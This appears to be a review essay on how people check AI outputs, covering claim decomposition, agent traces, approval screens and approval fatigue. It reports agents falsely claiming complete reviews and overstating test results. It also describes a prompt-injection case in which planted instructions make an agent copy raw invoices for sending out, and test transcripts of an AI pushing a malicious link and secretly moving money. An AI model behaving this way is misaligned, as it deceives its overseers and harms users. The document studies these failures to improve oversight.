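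Nguyen and colleagues argue that the colours would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Given these acceptance rates, students would be more accurate with the colours than with plain text if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. But above about 78%, they would be even more accurate if they accepted every answer unread. The colours are therefore the most accurate of the three options only between about 75% and 78%, although they would also save time.

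Links work better when software can guarantee part of what they show. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), models write summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. To report a player's score, the model writes a reference to the cell that contains it, and software copies the number into the sentence. A reader can hover over the number to see where it came from. In 20 test cases, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right cell, compared with less than half when a simple program matched numbers to cells afterwards.

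People checked these texts about 20% faster and found the work easier. Speed alone doesn't show that they caught more errors, since the students with coloured reasoning were also faster. The links cover only the copied values. If a summary says that a player scored "a season-high 30 points", the reader can use the link to check the 30, but still has to find out whether it was a season high.

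## Breaking an answer into smaller checks

A highlight shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what to check. With decomposition, an interface instead splits an answer into small questions for people to answer. Someone who can't judge a long answer may still be able to judge one fact or step in it.

### Split, check, combine

One claim used in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) is that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty meant to extend the world trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a party to it. Software splits this claim into three parts: the GATS is a treaty, its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and all WTO members are parties to it. The evaluator reads a few passages about each part and marks that part true or false. The last step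 is to combine these verdicts. Because "and" joins the parts, the whole claim is true only if all three are.

Each stage can introduce errors. Suppose the software drops "all" from the last part and writes "WTO members are parties to the GATS". If one member were not a party, the original claim would be false, but the evaluator could reasonably mark every part true.

The evaluator can also misjudge a part of a correctly split answer. For example, if the search finds no passage about who joined the GATS, the evaluator may mark that part false even though nothing contradicts it.

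Other errors lie only in how the parts fit together. Suppose the claim were that all WTO members are parties to the GATS because it covers services. Both facts are true, but the explanation is wrong. Members are parties because WTO membership requires accepting the GATS. Someone who checked each fact separately would miss this error. Similarly, a painkiller and a blood-pressure tablet may be unsafe to take together even if each is safe alone.

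### How false alarms add up

Splitting an answer also gives the evaluator more chances to raise a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a correct ten-step answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Suppose the same reviewer flags 70% of faulty steps and each wrong answer has one faulty step. The table shows what happens if the reviewer rejects any answer with a flagged step.

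| Steps in the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 2.17 |
| 3 | 14% | 73% | 1.68 |
| 10 | 40% | 81% | 1.13 |
| 30 | 79% | 93% | 0.70 |

The reviewer judges single steps equally well in every row, but gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the number of steps grows. To reject no more than 10% of correct ten-step answers, the reviewer can wrongly flag only about 1% of sound steps. Splitting an answer into more parts therefore helps only if the smaller parts are much easier to judge.

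A reviewer can avoid rejecting many correct answers by checking a flagged step again before rejecting the whole answer. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the reviewer rejects only 2.5% of correct ten-step answers. The reviewer also rejects fewer wrong answers, 50% instead of 81%, but d′ rises from 1.13 to 1.97. A second person is more likely to give an independent judgment than the same person checking twice.

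Real judgments of single steps can be much less consistent than this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### When several small checks beat one large check

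Zhang and colleagues propose a mathematical model of when a series of small checks is reliable enough and one overall check is not. In the model, a person rejects an AI's claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it only after passing a set number of checks. Three quantities describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
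- c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that the AI supplies what the person needs for the check, if the claim is true.

If these are the same for all n checks, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

Both limits fall as the number of checks grows. More checks keep out more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. For some tasks, no number of checks meets both targets.

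The paper's example is an AI that claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are grids of numbers. A person could check the answer by redoing the whole multiplication, or take a shortcut by multiplying both the original matrices and the AI's answer by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. The shortcut takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. The paper assumes that people do the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, and in effect assumes that they do each shortcut correctly about 99.1% of the time.

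| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5% | 90% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five shortcut checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The five small checks meet both targets, while the full multiplication narrowly misses one. But this result depends on the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication. When Zhang and colleagues halve that difficulty, the full multiplication meets both targets too.

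The model also pessimistically assumes that a person who makes a slip will accept a false claim. In practice, someone who multiplies incorrectly will usually get a result that differs from the AI's and reject the answer. The full multiplication would then let through hardly any wrong answers, while five shortcuts could still let through about 3%. The advantage of small checks in this example may therefore come from how the model counts slips.

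Each shortcut also tests the whole answer at once, which most small checks can't do. The paper's other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at the same time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of covering it. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to meet the 5% target. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the broken requirement about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Someone who has a complete list of parts should usually check them all instead of sampling.

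Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the model's checks reliably. In the researchers' simulations, one AI questioned another about parts of its answer, but without the model's prescribed checks. On the GPQA science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. This may be because Haiku didn't know enough to judge the parts, in which case splitting the answer would not have helped.

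### Judging a claim part by part

A study by He and colleagues tested decomposition on 233 people, who each judged ten claims, including the one about the GATS. GPT-3.5 had split every claim into three parts, and a smaller model had checked each part against passages from Wikipedia. The system's overall verdict was right for seven of the ten claims. Participants answered on their own first, then saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer.

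One group judged each claim as a whole and saw only the system's overall verdict. A second group also judged each claim as a whole, but then saw the system's verdict on each part as well. A third group judged every part before seeing the same information. A fourth group did this too, but also rated how useful each passage was, which was meant to make them reflect more carefully. With three passages for each part, this meant 90 ratings.

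In the table, the acceptance rates, d′ and c follow from the paper's results for individual claims.

| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim | 86% | 66% | 71% | 0.69 | −0.76 |
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the system's parts | 86% | 76% | 67% | 0.38 | −0.88 |
| Judged each part | 80% | 66% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.62 |
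| Judged each part and rated the passages | 74% | 68% | 62% | 0.19 | −0.56 |

The simplest method had the highest accuracy, and even that was only about as good as accepting every verdict, which would have scored 70%.

He and colleagues conclude that judging each part of a claim can help when the system's verdict is misleading. The evidence is thin because the system's verdict was wrong on only three claims. People who judged each part did better on two of these claims than people who judged the whole claim and saw only the overall verdict (26% correct versus 9%, and 63% versus 59%), but worse on the third (15% versus 33%). On average, each group overruled about 34% of the wrong verdicts.

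The benefit is clearer next to the second group, which overruled only 24%. Seeing the system's verdict on each part seems to have made people more likely to accept its mistakes, and first judging each part for themselves may have prevented this.

Judging each part also led people to reject more correct verdicts. Most of the increase came from one true claim, about a Wampanoag chief's war service. The passages didn't settle one of the claim's three parts. People who judged the claim as a whole got it right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for those who judged each part. Those who judged each part may have treated a lack of evidence for one part as a reason to reject the whole claim. There was no such gap for the GATS claim, which 98% of those who judged each part got right.

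The reflection task made things worse. People who rated the passages found the work significantly more mentally demanding than the other groups did. They also accepted fewer correct verdicts than people who only judged the parts, but did not catch more wrong ones.

People who judged the parts got 73% of them right. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have judged all three parts correctly only 39% of the time. The half who judged the parts most accurately got 70% of the whole claims right, compared with 58% for the others. He et al. take this as a sign that careful work on the parts helps people judge whole claims, but people who are more careful or read better would probably do well at both.

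The researchers checked 40 candidate claims, kept 15 that the software had split correctly, and chose the final ten from those, so this experiment did not test bad splits.

### When the AI chooses the parts

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested decomposition on a much wider range of questions, along with an aid that didn't split questions up. Its 1,886 questions included factual searches, long stories, science problems and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. On the test questions used for the main comparison, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority votes of lay people.

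People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so confidence-based routing had little room to help and raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The researchers tested the two aids on 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident.

One aid showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The aid clearly helped only on questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other questions, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the AI had right.

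People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right, but also 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions were most useful when they gave people something specific to look for in a long text. Wrong suggestions could discourage people from working through a tedious problem they might have solved alone. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

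For the other aid, GPT-5 mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered each one. If its confidence in a subtask was below 80%, a person had to answer it. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. People had to answer only about 20% of the subtasks, though they could comment on the others.

Subtasks did not help overall. Individual results were 26.3% accurate with subtasks, compared with 28.4% for people without an aid. The table uses majority votes, which show how much the results varied by question type.

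| Type of question | Number | People unaided | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find by searching | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Reasoning puzzles and similar tasks | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| GPQA science questions | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
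| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The 25-point gain on long stories amounts to only four questions. It is also weak evidence that the method helps people check answers, because the AI handled 99.5% of the subtasks for these questions and the result was no better than the AI alone.

The factual searches are a better example of people and AI working together. People received almost half of the subtasks, and the combined answers beat both the AI and unaided people. As with the GATS claim, many of these questions involved facts that people could look up separately. But the gain over unaided people was just two questions out of 20.

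The paper's main text describes the result for deception as a gain of zero, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero. Bad splitting caused the drop. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini split this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Guessing yes or no would have been right some of the time, so the final answers may not have addressed the question at all.

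The other two kinds of failure also appeared. On some science questions, GPT-5 mini was at least 90% confident in every subtask and sent none to people, but its final answer was wrong. On some logic puzzles, it correctly translated each person's statement into formal logic but included no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. It left this, the hard part of the puzzle, to the final step, where people had no input.

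Smaller checks may work better when the person already knows what to look for. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people who use one AI to grade another's outputs. It picks out phrases and rates each one, rather than giving only an overall score. For example, in an explanation of immune cells for a young child, it might mark a phrase about "microscopic guns" as war imagery. With the tool, ten practitioners found 48% more cases where they considered the AI's grading wrong or inconsistent than they did with overall scores and written justifications. This is encouraging, but the practitioners' own judgment was the standard, so the experiment can't show how many of the additional cases were false alarms.

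### When the parts seem to confirm each other

Showing people separate verdicts can also make an answer more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

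The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

| Separate verdicts | Shown to people? | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 |
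| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 |

People accepted more advice of both kinds when they could see that the two verdicts agreed. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed barely changed their behavior. They may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, because the interface didn't explain whether it was a warning sign.

Outside this experiment, agreement might be evidence that the advice is right, and people would then have good reason to give it some weight. But the same model produced both verdicts here, so they could share a mistake. Likewise, if one unreliable article supplied the evidence for all three parts of the GATS claim, confirming all three would support the claim little more than confirming one. Only eight cars in each category had wrong advice, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

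### Checking only the statement of a proof

Breaking an answer into parts works best when software can check every part and how the parts fit together. This is possible for mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to judge each step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. A human reviewer who wrongly flagged one line in a million would raise about 17 false alarms. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and passed the kernel's checks on the same day. Two independently written kernels also accepted the whole proof.

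People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if a mistaken definition described numbers that can't exist, any statement about all such numbers would be true and easy to prove.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore lists a correct statement of the hypothesis as the first of its four conditions for accepting the proof. The statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A non-expert still has to trust the experts, but only about a short statement and the definitions behind it.

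People can also misunderstand a correct statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result about the equations of fluid flow was narrower than its announcement had suggested. The proof shows that a smooth fluid starting at rest can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. A fluid at rest moves only if something pushes it, so the result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. A reader who thought it also covered fluids with no outside force would be mistaken, even though every line of the proof is correct.

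Most answers people have to evaluate are much harder to state precisely. To express "this painkiller is safe for this man" in Lean, someone would have to define "safe" and specify how well his kidneys work. Lean could then check the reasoning, but not whether the description of his kidneys was true.

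## Activity records and approval screens for AI agents

An AI agent may open websites, edit files, send messages or spend money before it reports a result, so an evaluator has to judge what the agent did as well as what it produced. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that programmers who use coding agents do both during one task, although researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

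*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why actions are hard to judge. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is harmful only because of the earlier copying.

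The user's goal can change while the agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw people add dishes to an order once they knew what was on the menu. Some agent actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone the way a wrong answer can be rejected after reading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible action is just notifying the user.

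### What the screen shows

Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. It contains most of the elements found in other products:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | What people can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Mistakes in carrying them out |
| Action log | A description of each click, search or command | One important line among hundreds |
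| Screenshots | What the browser displayed | Pages the agent never opened |
| Final summary | The result and a short account of the work | Work the agent skipped |
| Approval request | The next important action | Earlier steps that make it harmful |

A plan is quick to read, but *Waypoint* (2026) found that people sometimes treated it as a substitute for the work and reviewed the code less closely. The log is more detailed, so people often skip it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said reading an agent's displayed reasoning took too much time or attention.

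Products also differ in when they ask for a decision. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time worked from start to finish and left people to inspect the final result. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked for frequent approvals at least some of the time, and the usual alternative was an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. Even with the setting "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, so people can't assume they have approved everything an agent did.

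### When the agent describes its own work

The final summary is the easiest part to read and often the least reliable, because the agent writes it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible tasks, such as checking a folder of mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in code. They then compared each agent's report with the record of files it had opened.

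In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive lines from at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

A report can also describe a real action but overstate what it showed. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Someone checking the log would have found the test but would still have had to notice that it didn't establish the agent's claim. The paper recommends that reports state which conditions the agent tested and what remains to be verified.

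### Three small studies of agent traces

An agent trace is a record of an agent's steps, actions and results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use traces to find mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, and eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 people in total. All of them worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

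In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The log also misled one person, who added two side dishes to a pizza order and believed an entry that listed three items in the cart when there were two.

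The second study tested three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People took longer with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for each of the others.

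People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that an agent looked up prices and compared them without showing that it guessed one of the prices. People also had trouble with the specification because it separated the facts from the process.

The third study therefore combined the two. The new screen kept the full trace and added a list of assumptions and a list of requirements, with each requirement marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking on any of these items led to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

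| | Ordinary trace | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence overall (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors faster with the new screen, but they didn't find more of them. The paper's percentages and averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. Accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted all 24 right answers with the new screen, compared with 22 with the ordinary trace.

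People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether the answer they accepted was right. With the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new screen, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so a manager could not have used confidence to decide which answers to check again.

The green check marks may have contributed, because the researchers wrote the annotations by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace showed it as met, even if the agent was mistaken. This is realistic, since software that relies on the agent's account would make the same mistake. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the screens. With so few people, only the rise in confidence after a missed error has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly.

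Another interface produced better results, but on an easier task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people look up facts in agent traces, such as how long a stage of the work had taken, but didn't ask them to judge whether the agent had done its job properly. Participants were 38% faster with a redesigned display than with an existing one, and they answered 93% of the questions correctly, up from 80%.

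### Checks that could not have revealed the defect

People can also actively examine an agent's work and still learn nothing about the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

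Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily identified the visible failures, but the experiment doesn't give a comparable detection rate for these because participants couldn't hand in code until it passed the checks.

One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers sorted the attempts by how far people got towards such a diagnostic check:

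| What people did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a generic check, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found it with a targeted check and fixed it | 26 |
| Found it in another way and fixed it | 2 |

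In 34 of the 43 cases where people left a defect unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, although they made additional checks about as often as before. They either chose their checks better or understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

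The overall rate depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. People resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a task called "Conflicts". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show which requirements no test has covered. This would address the most common failure in the table, but they did not evaluate the idea.

### Approving one action at a time

Approval requests are supposed to prevent harmful actions, but people see so many requests that they may stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider this problem, called approval fatigue, a core weakness.

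Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The command would not really have run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

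Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't risking their own files. Even with these limitations, they missed so many obvious dangers that manual approval looks unreliable in long sessions. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, which suggests they pay more attention to some decisions than others.

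People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and email. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They had advantages over Anthropic's testers, because the requests were in plain language, supervision was their only job, and unwanted actions were common.

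Another group of 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions, after statistical adjustment. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. They received an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who approved everything individually, so fewer requests did not by itself make people more careful. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

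### The same facts, organised by consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen could expose harm that depends on earlier steps, as in the invoice example. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned each person one of four screens. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log. The last contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

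In the table, d′ and c follow from the approval rates.

| Screen | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

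Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information, and the effect of organising that information is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

More information also made people stricter in general. Between the short description and the full log, their bias toward rejecting requests (c) rose by about three standard errors, while their ability to tell good requests from bad ones (d′) rose by only about 1.3 standard errors, even if every decision is treated as independent. The evidence that a full log makes people reject more requests is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them reject the right ones.

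This matters when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions but also block about 58 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if an unsafe action did more than about 19 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate one, which could well be true of leaked invoices. In practice, people would probably approve more requests of both kinds if they seldom saw an unsafe one.

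### How well the design principles hold up

The consequence screen follows four principles: show the exact action, repeat the user's instruction, state the combined consequence and link each statement to evidence.

The effect of showing the exact action was the easiest to isolate, because the first two screens differed in nothing else. Unsafe approvals fell by about 12 percentage points, though a difference this large could be due to chance. Exact details also help only if people can interpret them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

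The experiment repeated the user's instruction and showed the log at the same time, so it can't separate their benefits. Someone reviewing the invoice request would need to know that the user had asked for totals only. But the original instruction can become outdated when people change their goals, as they did in Magentic-UI. The instruction also doesn't cover choices the user never considered, such as whether the aquarium prices were for local residents. Participants in the second trace study praised the list of assumptions for showing such choices, and some used it to find errors.

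Stating the consequence probably helps, but the statement has to be specific. Yan's rules also dealt with consequences, but "spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass they hadn't. Even a specific statement may leave out too much. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the consequence screen or the log.

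Nobody has tested the consequence screen without its links to evidence, so the links' effect is unknown. In the third trace study, similar links helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. The source of the statements may matter more than the links. Hossain and colleagues' design takes facts from software that records the agent's actions independently. The check marks in the trace study repeated the agent's own claims, including false ones, and people who missed errors became more confident. Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct statements and have not yet tested what happens when one is wrong.

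### Testing whether reviewers understand the work

An approval on record doesn't show that anyone understood what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that AI companies test that understanding. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and question the people responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain, without AI help, how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They would get too little notice to study the work just for the meeting.

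For each important aspect, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. If nobody could, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until someone on the team could. Failing to answer adequately would not affect anyone's performance review, since people might otherwise hide what they don't know.

Auditors could check only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

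1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. At the lower rate, auditors would therefore also need to look for warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

Asking people for an explanation is a sensible test because it can expose the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that they understand something better than they do. But nobody has shown that teams that pass such audits catch more errors. In the silent-defect study, seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and six beginners resolved 17%, which suggests that knowledge helps, although the groups were small.

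Even a person who understands the work can approve the next request without reading it. Companies could measure this separately by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that has been disabled, as Anthropic did with its testers. This would give them a detection rate, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring instead of only checking that an approval step exists. However, the inserted requests may be easier to recognise than real ones, particularly when a real request is dangerous because of what the agent did ten steps earlier.

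## When the aid appears and what the evaluator must do first

A reviewer who approves requests without reading them already has the information needed to catch a bad one, so adding more will not help. Some researchers have instead made people think before they see the AI's answer. For example, the chatbot could ask the man with high blood pressure whether he thinks the painkiller is safe before it gives its own advice.

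| When the aid appears | Bias it should reduce | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At once | None | No extra time |
| After a delay | Anchoring, if people form an opinion while they wait | The wait, even for easy cases |
| On request | Automation bias, and resentment of unwanted advice | A click, and missed help for people who are confidently wrong |
| After the person answers | Anchoring | Doing the whole task, and perhaps defending a bad first answer |
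| Reasoning only, with the final answer withheld | Automation bias | Working out what the AI would have answered |

Most of these designs assume that people can form a useful opinion without the AI. The man with high blood pressure would only be guessing. A kidney specialist could answer well, but she would be doing the work the AI was supposed to save her. Even a 30-second delay on each of the forty answers she has to approve before lunch would add up to 20 minutes.

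The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports that fewer people finished a set of questions attentively when they had to take extra steps. Without AI, people took a median of about 6 minutes, and 94% finished attentively. When they had to message a chatbot before each answer, they took almost 10 minutes and 70% finished attentively. When the chatbot also withheld its answers and encouraged them to reflect, the time was the same but the share fell to 65%. If the least patient people drop out, an experiment that analyses only those who finish may overstate how well such a design works.

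### Choosing low-carbohydrate meals

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where doctors use steps such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained its choices. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed that ingredient in the picture, so an attentive person could notice the mistake.

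Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The third row is an estimate from the first two.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
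| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
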